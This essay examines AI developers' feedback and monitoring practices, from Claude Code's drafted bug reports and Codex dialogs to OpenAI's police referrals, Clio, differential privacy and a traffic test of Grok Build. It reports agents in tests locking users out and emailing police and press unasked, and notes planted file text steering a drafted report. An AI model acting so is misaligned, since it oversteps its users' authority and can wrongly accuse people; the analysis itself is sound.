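These terms have also become less protective. In August 2025 Anthropic kept feedback transcripts for only 30 days, "given their potentially sensitive nature", and promised not to train generative models on them. A programmer who still relies on those terms would be wrong on both points. The retention period should appear next to the transcript setting, where the user decides.

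One argument for including the transcript by default is that a summary might well have left out the idle time that triggered Claude Code's memory fault. Another is that someone who opens the review screen has chosen to spend time on the report and can see the setting. But EU law doesn't accept a pre-ticked box as consent, and a setting that starts at yes looks much like one. Anthropic could leave the setting blank and require the user to choose before sending, which would take one key press.

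### Judging a summary that the model wrote

When Claude drafts the report, the user doesn't have to write anything, which removes much of the effort that stops people from reporting faults. But the user then starts from the model's version of events. If Claude misunderstood the problem, its draft will probably contain the same misunderstanding, written clearly enough to seem right. The draft may also contain invented details, as many answers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did.

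The programmer can notice some of these errors because they know what they asked for, whether the result was useful and whether Acme's name should appear. They can't easily tell whether the search timed out because of a large folder, a slow disk or a fault in Claude Code. A user's approval therefore shows that the user agreed to send the report, but it is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Anthropic's engineers need to know which parts the user changed or confirmed, and which the user accepted without reading.

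Text planted in a file could also influence a draft. The report can only go to Anthropic, so an attacker couldn't use it to collect the client's data directly, but could try to make Claude put a password in the details or describe a fault that never happened. A programmer might catch either one by reading the details, but not if they send the report from the card without reading them.

Users also need a way to complain that doesn't depend on the model. In Claude Code they can press `w` in the queue to write their own report, or type `/bug`. Claude can end a session if a user keeps sending abusive messages after a warning. The program then blocks new prompts and most commands, but `/feedback` still works, so a user who thinks the model ended the session wrongly can report it without the model's help.

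### Who controls the cards

Anthropic can change the limit of three cards per session from its servers, without releasing a new version. This lets it lower the limit quickly if a faulty model starts drafting a report every few minutes. It can also raise the limit without asking the user, and a user who sees ten cards a day will probably read each one less carefully.

Users can hide the cards by setting `feedbackDrafts` to `quiet`, which keeps the drafts and the count. Setting it to `off` stops Claude from queuing drafts, and `CLAUDE_CODE_SEND_FEEDBACK=0` does so for one session. An administrator's choice overrides the user's, so an operator can prevent staff from sending drafts about a client's code, but can also turn drafting on for an employee who had turned it off. Unwanted drafts are a nuisance, but they are unlikely to cause a leak because the employee still has to send each report.

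Claude Code offers the tool only in interactive terminal sessions on the user's own machine that connect to the Claude API. Automated runs, cloud sessions and customers who use Amazon Bedrock or another cloud provider don't get it. Excluding automated runs makes sense because there may be nobody to read the draft. Anthropic also leaves the tool out for organisations with zero data retention and for those with its settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. If a zero-retention session offers the tool anyway, drafts stay on the machine and sending fails with an error message.

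Because of these exclusions, Anthropic will also learn little from drafts about failures that may occur only in long automated runs, when no person is watching, or about problems that may affect hospitals and banks but not other users.

The queue can also lose reports. If the programmer leaves an interactive session running overnight and one early fault causes ten more, Claude may draft a report on each. When it queues the eleventh, Claude Code deletes the oldest, which probably describes the original fault. Grouping drafts about the same tool and error would avoid this, as would keeping the first draft and deleting a later one.

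### How Codex asks

OpenAI's Codex sends feedback only after the user has run the `/feedback` command and confirmed, according to OpenAI's *Codex Telemetry* (2026). The report contains a category and an optional note. Logs are opt-in and cover the most recent part of the session, up to about four megabytes. In the command-line version, the user types `/feedback` and follows prompts to include logs or diagnostics (OpenAI, *Slash commands in Codex CLI*). In the desktop app, the user can choose to share the current session and receives a session ID after submitting (OpenAI, *Troubleshooting*).

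Sending a Codex report therefore takes more effort than sending Claude's draft, and the user has to remember that the command exists, although Codex mentions `/feedback` when a user interrupts its work. In both products, sending the transcript is a separate decision. Codex asks the user about it, while Claude Code sets the answer in advance.

The wording of such a question matters, as an earlier change to Codex's code illustrates. OpenAI's *Improve feedback (#5661)* replaced a long explanation with a shorter set of menus:

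| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| What the dialog said about the logs | They may include the full conversation, with prompts, tool calls and results | They are the current session's logs, for troubleshooting |
| Retention and use | 90 days, solely for troubleshooting and diagnosis | Not stated in the dialog |
| Checking the contents | The dialog gave the location of a file with the exact logs | No file location |
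| What "Yes" sent | The recent logs | The recent logs and, if available, the saved record of the session |
| What "No" sent | Nothing | The category, any note, the Codex version and the session's ID |

The new menus are quicker, and they let users report faults, good results or suggestions. But after the change the program uploaded more and explained less. "No" also came to mean "send the report without logs", so a user who wanted to send nothing had to press Esc. Users can easily misread that option when the screen asks only "Upload logs?". OpenAI may have revised the dialog since, and it mentioned only the recent logs in its January 2026 description.

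OpenAI advises users who share logs to check them first for sensitive information, and it lists the folders where Codex stores them. That is good advice, but users in the middle of a task are much less likely to follow it if they have to look up the folder on a help page. The earlier dialog showed the file's location next to the question.

Organisations can turn off `/feedback` in a configuration file, and Codex then rejects any submission, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. OpenAI also counts submissions by category and by whether they included logs. This gives it a rough measure of how many users are willing to report a problem but not to share the session, without looking at anyone's code.

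### Crash reports that users could inspect

Software makers faced the same problem before AI assistants. When the Firefox browser crashes, a separate window lets the user choose whether to report the crash to Mozilla, the browser's maker, and whether to include the address of the page they were on. A "Details" button lists the fields in the report, such as the version and the time since the last crash. Below the list is a note that the report also contains technical information about the state of the program.

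That technical information is a copy of part of the program's memory, and the window doesn't display it. Displaying it wouldn't help most people, because a memory dump is mainly numbers. Collecting less data of this kind, as Microsoft did, protects users better than a preview. Firefox's preview works well for the fields a user can read. The page address has its own checkbox because it is the field most likely to embarrass someone.

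An AI transcript is different, because it consists mostly of text that a programmer can understand. The difficulty is its length.

### Whether anyone can check a transcript

Four megabytes of text is roughly 700,000 English words, which would take about 47 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most sessions are shorter, and much of a log is repetition and formatting, but even a small part of one can be too long to check. By default, Anthropic lets Claude read up to 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of a file at once. That is about 19,000 words of ordinary English, or 75 minutes of reading, and the programmer may have seen only a file name on screen.

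Users who rely on memory will mostly recall what they typed, but in *Soei*'s sessions the programmer's own prompts made up only about 3% of the records with apparent credentials. Remembering that they typed no password therefore gives users almost no protection against sending credentials.

Searching the file works better than reading it. In a minute or two, the programmer can search for "Acme", the names of colleagues and the first few characters of known passwords. But they have to know what to search for, so they would miss a customer's name that Claude read from a database or a sentence about plans to change the company's contracts.

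People also disagree about what is sensitive, as the two people who checked Vats and colleagues' records often did. A programmer deciding at the end of a workday whether a whole transcript is safe to send probably has a harder task than they did.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how well users check reports from AI sessions. Anthropic could run one cheaply with volunteers and invented projects, by planting a client's name, a password and a business plan in each transcript and counting how many the volunteers remove before sending it. It could then compare the results for full transcripts with those for one-page excerpts. Until someone does this, a developer shouldn't treat user review as a safeguard for anything longer than a page or two.

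### What the developer loses when users decline

Letting users review reports reduces the number that developers receive. Suppose a failure affects one session in 100,000, the model drafts a report half the time, and users send one draft in ten, so 5% of failures are reported. In a million sessions, the failure would occur about ten times and the developer would receive 0.5 reports on average, with a 39% chance of receiving at least one. If the program sent every draft automatically, the developer would receive five reports on average and almost certainly at least one.

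For a common fault, the difference hardly matters. If file search fails in one session in 1,000, the same 5% yields about 50 reports from a million sessions. That is more than an engineer needs to find the cause, so the developer has little reason to send such reports without asking. The case for doing so is strongest when failures are rare and serious.

The reports that users decline to send also differ from the ones they send. A programmer working on a hobby project has little to lose by sharing the session, but one under contract to a bank will probably refuse. The developer will therefore see fewer faults from confidential projects than from public and personal ones. It can partly correct for this by comparing the reports with content-free counts of tool failures, which show whether a fault also occurs where nobody reports it.

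The developer learns nothing from a discarded draft, because it can't see why the user discarded it. The user may have found the draft wrong, private, trivial or badly timed, and each reason calls for a different response. For example, Anthropic should change the model's instructions if most discarded drafts are wrong, and ask for less information if most are private. The program could let the user choose one of these reasons when discarding a draft, and send only that choice. Giving a reason would have to be optional, since the user has just declined to send something.

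### Making the review easier

Making the report short enough to read would be the most useful change. For the failed file search, the program could attach the five search commands and their error messages, copied directly from the log so that the model can't alter them. The programmer can read these ten lines in under a minute and see that one contains `acme-billing`. If the engineers need more, they can ask for it, as Microsoft did with crashes.

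When a longer record is unavoidable, the program can highlight the passages most likely to be sensitive. Users may then assume the rest is safe, but even the best detectors miss some sensitive items. Highlighting also loses its value if there are too many false alarms, and pattern scanners produce many.

A list may work better than highlighting. The program could collect every name, web address, file path and possible password in the transcript and show each one once, with a box to remove it everywhere. The five access tokens that recurred in *Soei*'s sessions would take up only five lines. A list also includes items that a detector would not flag, such as an unfamiliar company's name that the programmer would recognise as the client's. It reduces the work of checking, but it can't show a confidential plan spread over several sentences, so the programmer still needs the option to send nothing.

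It also helps to let users review a report later, as Claude Code's queue does, because a programmer who has just watched a tool fail five times wants to get back to work. A developer could add a short delay after the user presses send, so that someone who pressed the wrong key or remembers the contract has an hour to cancel. The delay would hardly matter for an ordinary fault, but it could during an outage, since Lovable's agents sometimes reported trouble before its own alerts did. To avoid this, the program can send an error code at once, if the user has already agreed to that, and hold back the text. A draft the user hasn't approved should never be sent when the delay ends, because that would make the queue an opt-out system.

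Withdrawing a report after it is sent is harder because the developer has to find it, which an ID makes possible. Codex gives the user a session ID. Claude Code shows a receipt ID when the user sends a draft from the queue, but only a tick and the word "Sent" when they send a report from the card. Anthropic's description doesn't mention a way to use the receipt to delete a report. Claude Code also deletes its local draft on sending, so the user may have no copy of the report and be unable to tell the client exactly which details it contained.

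A good receipt would include a copy of the report, the date on which the developer will delete it and a command to delete it sooner. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, so a user who can send a report with two key presses shouldn't have to write to the privacy team to withdraw it. The developer can remove the report from its own systems and ask contractors such as Sentry to do the same. But it can't easily undo the effects of an engineer reading the report or a model being trained on it, and it has no control over copies of a public GitHub issue. A developer that promises withdrawal should therefore wait for a stated period before using a report for training, and tell users when that period ends.

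## Reports sent without asking the user

Asking permission to report a failed file search works because the programmer and the developer both want the search fixed. But a user who poses a danger, such as someone using a chatbot to plan an attack, won't approve a report about the plan, and a draft that waits in a queue for 30 days won't help the intended victim.

Developers therefore examine some conversations without asking the user. This seldom requires a new upload, because the developer of a cloud model already receives the conversation in order to run the model. The user may still not expect a program to search the conversation, an employee to read it, or the company to pass it to the police.

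### Who wants more reporting, and who wants less

OpenAI staff have disagreed about when to report users to the police. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, people from several departments met in the summer of 2025 and reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, but its lawyers and, reportedly, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted more privacy for users. The company also worried about the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families.

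In one case, a teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not tell the police, and as far as its employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees looked at the messages and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the case didn't meet the standard for a referral, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. OpenAI closed the account, but the user opened a new one, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

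Victims' families and the province have sued OpenAI, and the province argues that the company should have warned the police (*OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*). Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it, but unlike OpenAI, they hadn't seen the messages.

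One of the two main arguments for less reporting is that people speak less freely when they think someone may be listening. When OpenAI disclosed its policy of calling the police, Al-Sibai reported on the technology site Futurism that many people were furious. Users may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* mentions an Australian study in which children seemed more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. A child who fears that the police will come may tell neither. No company has published a measurement of how many conversations its monitoring prevents, and it would be hard to make one.

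The second argument is that even a very good detector would mostly flag people who aren't planning violence, because those who are planning it are so rare. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot in a week and ten of them are planning an attack. A program flags nine of the ten and one in 1,000 of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Even if human reviewers recognise all nine and correctly dismiss 99% of the rest, about 100 people are still wrongly flagged.

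| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
| Users that week | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the program | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Left after human review | 9 | About 100 |

These figures are invented, but real ones would follow a similar pattern. An employee reads the private conversations of 10,000 innocent people, and if the company refers everyone still flagged after that review, about eleven of every twelve police visits are to the wrong person. Raising the threshold spares most of those people but misses some of the nine. No threshold avoids both kinds of error, and OpenAI's investigators and lawyers were arguing over where to set it.

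### From a flag to the police

OpenAI first described its practice publicly in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post from 26 August that was mainly about users in mental distress. It fills in the details in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that compare files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material.
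2. When they flag an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
3. Investigators assess the escalated cases against structured criteria, with help from mental-health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

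This standard is worded much like the earlier one, "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which OpenAI used when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But OpenAI now accepts that a conversation can meet the standard even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date, and it has said that it would refer the shooter's account today.

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The Wall Street Journal's rough estimate was 15 to 30 a year, and by that measure the rate is now more than 25 times higher. Growth in ChatGPT's use may explain some of the increase, but surely not most of it.

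OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports. One is about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT for two months to talk through killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

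If the lawyer is right, that is a serious fault in the procedure. ChatGPT reportedly played along with the Texas teenager for hours and advised him on where to enter the school. Someone who read only the teenager's messages would misjudge how the conversation developed. The company also has a motive to leave out ChatGPT's replies, because they may be evidence against it. A referral should include both sides of the conversation.

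The other case, of cyberstalking in Florida, appears to be the one that bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину* describes, citing the German newspaper Bild. A 25-year-old man had written in detail about abducting, raping and killing his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. A court gave the man eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun.

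Two cases out of more than 200 can't show how often OpenAI was wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI also didn't break the referrals down by place or outcome, or say how many accounts it had banned or paused.

AI companies can also intervene without involving the police. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such chats (CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*). An innocent novelist would lose an afternoon to a mistake of this kind, while a mistaken police referral could bring armed officers to the door. But the milder measures don't stop someone determined, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account showed.

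Anthropic publishes more about its errors, though its figures cover bans and not referrals. In the second half of 2024 it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). A year later it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. It therefore upheld about 96% of contested bans and reversed just over one in 1,000 bans overall. These figures don't measure the error rate, because only about 3% of banned users appealed. Many of the others were probably spammers with thousands of automated accounts, but some may have been innocent people who gave up. Bans then jumped to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Without a breakdown, a reader can't tell whether misuse grew, detection improved or a single spam network inflated the total.

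Better detectors can reduce false alarms without missing more real cases. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a program that looks for child sexual abuse in images. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, so each flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive (The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*). Threats are probably harder to detect accurately, because a crime writer can write the same sentence as someone planning a murder.

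### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A developer often wants to know what many users are doing, not what one of them did. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to answer such questions without employees reading conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes down a few features, such as its language and what the user wanted. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out private details.
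2. A program converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together.
3. The program discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A final model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

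If the freelance programmer had discussed Acme's loyalty discount in an ordinary chat, Clio's first step might summarise the conversation as "fix a discount rule in billing software". An analyst would see only a group of conversations with a title like "Debug pricing and invoicing code". Clio's definition of private information covers small organisations as well as people, so the name of a 15-person client should also be removed.

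Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information, but an audit of that size would probably miss a leak that happens once in a million conversations. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which small developers can afford.

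Clio also produced some of the best public evidence on false alarms. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers with a model's judgement of how worrying each conversation was. The results broadly matched (the correlation across groups of conversations was 0.71), but the classifiers wrongly flagged conversations in which people wanted help with their CVs, asked ordinary programming questions that touched on security, or described the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

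This kind of analysis has an advantage over feedback buttons for the developer of a coding assistant, because it doesn't depend on who volunteers. It might also reveal failures that users can't see, such as calculator hacking, if someone thinks to ask the first model about them. But Clio shows only patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for a single case of extreme misuse, and it couldn't have replaced the reviewers who read the Tumbler Ridge messages.

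When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off two privacy protections so that it can find the accounts responsible. It doesn't remove small groups of conversations, and it skips the final audit. It can link the results to individual users, so it limits access to a small number of authorised staff. This is how it found a network of accounts that were mass-producing text to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the rules. Staff investigate before they act, and don't ban accounts on Clio's output alone. Users deserve to know whether Anthropic is analysing their conversations for an anonymous survey or to find misuse.

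The survey version also has a weakness, because Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider can undermine these protections by planting conversations, and that the final audit missed major leaks. In the experiments, an attacker who already knew a person's age, sex and one symptom could learn that person's illness from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, and the attack was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

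Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, so no real person's data leaked. The attack succeeds less often when the system analyses many conversations at once. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how practical the attack is, and said it was working on better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, however, it began a trial that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from it. It also commissioned an outside audit, whose testers couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who both plants conversations and reads the results, and that wider access makes such an attacker more likely. They seem right about the gap, though the attack would be much harder on the live service than on their own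 copy.

### Adding noise to hide one person

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about any one person. The program adds random noise to each result before releasing it. Formally, a program M satisfies the definition if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ only in one person's contribution, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

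The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values mean more noise. Many systems use a slightly looser version that allows a tiny probability of exceeding the limit.

Suppose a developer publishes how many people in a town asked its assistant about bankruptcy, and a neighbour of Maria's already knows that exactly 120 other people asked. If the developer publishes 121, the neighbour knows that Maria asked too. With ε = 1, the simplest method adds noise that falls between −3 and +3 about 95% of the time, so the developer might publish 119 or 122 whether or not Maria asked. Any published number is at most about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. If the neighbour previously thought there was a 50% chance that Maria had asked, the published number can raise that to at most 73%. The developer still learns what it needs to know, that about 120 people are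 worried about bankruptcy.

The protection weakens each time the developer publishes another such figure from the same data, because the factors multiply. After five figures, the neighbour's 50% could become 99% in the worst case. A well-designed system therefore limits how often anyone can use the same data.

Google has combined this method with secure hardware. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how it works in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's phones:

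1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it.
2. Google's servers hold the key in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the owner of the machine can't read. The key service gives the key only to programs on the phone's list.
3. Inside another such environment, a small language model sorts each transcript into a category, such as "note to self" or "business meeting".
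4. A program counts the categories, adds noise and releases only the totals.

Google publishes the code, and before uploading anything the phone checks that a public log contains the key service's software and the list of permitted programs. Outsiders can therefore check what happens to the data without having to trust Google. Developers can ask the model a different question, such as whether the user is frustrated, without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise protects any answer the model gives. A coding assistant's developer could use such a system to estimate how often file search annoys people, but not to find out why it fails.

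*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes several remaining weaknesses. An observer may still learn something from the length of the encrypted data, the timing of the programs or their patterns of memory use. The design assumes that the chip maker doesn't collude with Google, and outsiders can't verify that the data is deleted on schedule. The technical paper also applies its privacy guarantee to each upload, so a person who uploads many times has weaker protection than the value of ε suggests, although Lagzdin and Ramage describe the protection in Recorder as covering each user.

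Google uses the system in Recorder only for people who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". So Google gives the strongest protection described here to users who have already agreed, while most developers give weaker protection to users they never asked.

A related Google design, Urania, produces written summaries like Clio's. A program counts keywords within each group of conversations and adds noise to the counts so that only common keywords remain. A model then writes the summary from those keywords without seeing any conversation. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a sensitive conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified imitation of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. The gap is small, and the imitation lacked most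 of Clio's protections, so the test doesn't show how Urania compares with the real system. Urania's stronger protection also meant that its summaries covered fewer topics. A codename that 200 employees mention would still look like a common keyword, because the method protects single conversations and not a company's secrets.

### When the model reports someone itself

In all these systems the developer decides what to look for and people decide whom to tell, but an AI agent that can send email could make both decisions itself. Anthropic described such behaviour in May 2025 in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4. Testers placed the model in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of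 systems and emailing the police and the press. Anthropic noted that earlier models had done this too, though less readily, and warned that an agent with incomplete or misleading information could accuse the wrong people.

Agrawal and colleagues later compared models from different companies using WhistleBench, a set of test scenarios they built in which agents come across staged misconduct while doing ordinary work. They counted as a report any attempt to send information outside the conversation without the user's instruction or confirmation, even to a company's own compliance team. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complex or they had an obvious alternative. This sensitivity to wording is a reason for caution, because whether an agent reports a crime shouldn't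 depend on how its instructions are phrased.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets out how it wants Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation could be right in principle, once other options have run out. For now, it wants Claude to treat such reporting as essentially ruled out, because Claude's judgement isn't reliable enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling these reports. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it is working for or decline to continue.

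A report to the developer is easier to defend than a report to the police. The developer can compare the model's account with the conversation, look for similar cases and drop the matter if the model was wrong. If the developer runs the model and keeps the conversations, it could also have found most of the same information with its own scanning. The main objection comes from customers. A law firm or a hospital would be unlikely to use an assistant that might send confidential files to a technology company whenever the assistant became suspicious, and a zero-retention contract would give little protection if the model could make exceptions.

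One strong argument for reports to outsiders is that developers don't always act. OpenAI's leaders were warned about the Tumbler Ridge shooter and didn't pass the warning on. A developer also can't be expected to report its own crimes. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing by the company that made them, through a set procedure. The agent first tells the company's compliance staff. It goes to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the case is urgent or the staff fail to act. Someone checks that reliable evidence doesn't contradict the claim, and investigators keep the reporter's identity sealed. For example, a program that handles cookie consent could notice that a site collects data from people who refused, and start by telling the site's owner. DeepSeek's session logs leave the machine after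 the user turns telemetry off, which would be a good case for this procedure.

Slavkovik and colleagues keep reports about users out of this scheme to avoid what they call "random snitching". They treat such reports as exceptions to a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's. They discuss two cases from earlier work, a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that detects a teenager's marijuana, and personally favour very strong protection for the home. Most people would probably want the speaker to report the plot but not want the house to report the marijuana. It is difficult to write a rule that separates the two cases and that a machine will follow.

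The case against letting models contact the police on their own is stronger than the case against a human informant. An employee who suspects fraud can ask colleagues, wait a week or consult a lawyer, while an agent often sees one folder of files and can't tell fraud from a training exercise, a novel or planted evidence. It also repeats its mistakes. If an agent wrongly reports one session in 100,000, a service with ten million sessions a day would make 100 false accusations daily. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that EU law protects people who report wrongdoing, but that nobody has settled who is liable when a machine makes a wrong report, or whether the law protects someone who delegates reporting to a machine.

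Given the available evidence, a model that suspects its user of wrongdoing should refuse to help and say why. At most, it should also alert a person at the developer or the operator through a channel the user knows about. People should decide whether to involve the police.

### Conditions for skipping permission

A developer has good reason to send a report without asking the user only when asking would defeat the report's purpose, as with a planned attack, the sexual abuse of children or organised fraud. A failed file search doesn't qualify, because most programmers have no reason to hide the fault and enough of them will agree to report it. Training a better product doesn't qualify either. Even with a good reason, the developer should meet five conditions.

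Users should know in advance that the developer scans conversations, that a person may read them and that the police may receive them. OpenAI tells users in its *Usage policies* (2026), the version in force since 20 November, that it monitors compliance. That is much less specific than its April post, and few people read either. Al-Sibai found the original disclosure about the police in the middle of a long post on another subject. A sentence on the sign-up screen would inform users far better. It might alert a few careful criminals, but they probably already assume that their conversations are monitored.

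A system built to find murderers can also be used to find union organisers. Jenkins and colleagues ask what happens when others with access to the same data repurpose surveillance that was meant to protect people. The developer should keep the purpose of these reports narrow by listing the harms it looks for and not using what it finds for advertising, product research or general training.

Limiting who can read conversations reduces the harm from each false alarm. OpenAI has previewed a method called Private Safety Processing for customers with zero data retention. Its software analyses content in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff can't see the content, and the company keeps only narrowly defined signals of abuse. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for business customers. Neither company has announced anything like this for consumers, whose conversations contain most of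 the private confessions.

When ChatGPT suspends an account over a request for child abuse material, the user receives an email with the reason, the length of the suspension and a link for appeals, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. But OpenAI also hides the flagged chat, so the user must contest the suspension from memory. Although there are good reasons not to redisplay some of this material, OpenAI could at least show users their own words. Someone OpenAI has reported to the police is worse off, since they may not find out until officers arrive. OpenAI should tell them once the investigation allows it, and correct the record with the police if it made a mistake.

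**Published counts.** OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and another every six months (Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). It hasn't said which figures the report will contain. The useful ones would be how many conversations its systems flagged, how many employees read and how many it referred to the police, by country, along with how many referrals the police found to be groundless. It is harder to estimate how many dangerous users OpenAI missed, because that means reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Sampling only volunteers would miss the people OpenAI most needs to find, because they wouldn't volunteer.

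## Testing whether the controls work

Users can check what leaves their own computers, though they have to trust a developer about what happens on its servers. In July 2026 a researcher using mostly free software found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was uploading whole projects. xAI had marketed the tool with the claim "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session", according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

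### Catching Grok Build

The researcher publishes under a pseudonym and tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac. Grok Build encrypts its traffic, so a simple recording would have shown how much data left and where it went, but not what it contained. cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, describes a way round this that anyone can repeat:

1. cereblab installed mitmproxy, a free program that stands between an application and the internet, and told the Mac to trust its certificate (a file that vouches for a server's identity). Some applications accept only their own maker's certificate, which defeats this method. Grok Build accepted the proxy's.
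2. cereblab started Grok Build with its traffic routed through the proxy. The proxy decrypted each request, recorded its destination, its size and the server's response, and passed it on.
3. Every file in the test project contained a canary, a unique made-up string. One file held a fake API key and a fake database password.
4. After each run, cereblab searched the saved traffic for the canaries.

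When Grok Build read the file of fake secrets, it sent the contents to the model unredacted. Any cloud assistant has to send the model what it reads, but Grok Build also put the same text into an archive and sent it to a separate storage address.

cereblab filled a 12 GB project with random data to find out what else went to that address. Random data doesn't compress, so the size of an upload shows roughly how much of the project is in it. The model received 192 KB in five requests, while the storage address received 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, before cereblab stopped the capture. Nearly all of it came in 73 chunks of about 75 MB, and xAI's server accepted every one.

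The size of an upload doesn't show what is in it, so cereblab ran another test on a small real project. It told the assistant to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build still uploaded a Git bundle, a single file containing a project and its change history from the version-control program Git. cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured bundle with an ordinary Git command and found the canary in a file the assistant had never opened. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

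If the freelance programmer had asked Grok Build to correct one typo in the client's billing system, xAI could have received all of the system's tracked code and every earlier version of it. Those earlier versions can contain passwords that someone deleted from the files long ago.

During the small-project test, cereblab had turned off "Improve the model", the setting most users would try first. The upload still went ahead, and xAI's server was still sending the program settings that allowed it. Turning off "Improve the model" affects training but doesn't stop data from being sent.

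The earlier 12 GB test had used default settings, a free account and a different project, so if the upload had stopped, cereblab couldn't have known which change was responsible. The upload continued, so these differences don't matter here.

### What the captures did not settle

cereblab also published a list of what the tests hadn't proved. They don't show that xAI trained on the code or that its staff read it. The 12 GB capture ended while data was still flowing, and cereblab hadn't kept the logs of three smaller runs. The fake secrets didn't look like real keys, so Grok Build might have had a filter that recognised real ones. cereblab also didn't test files that Git has instructions to ignore.

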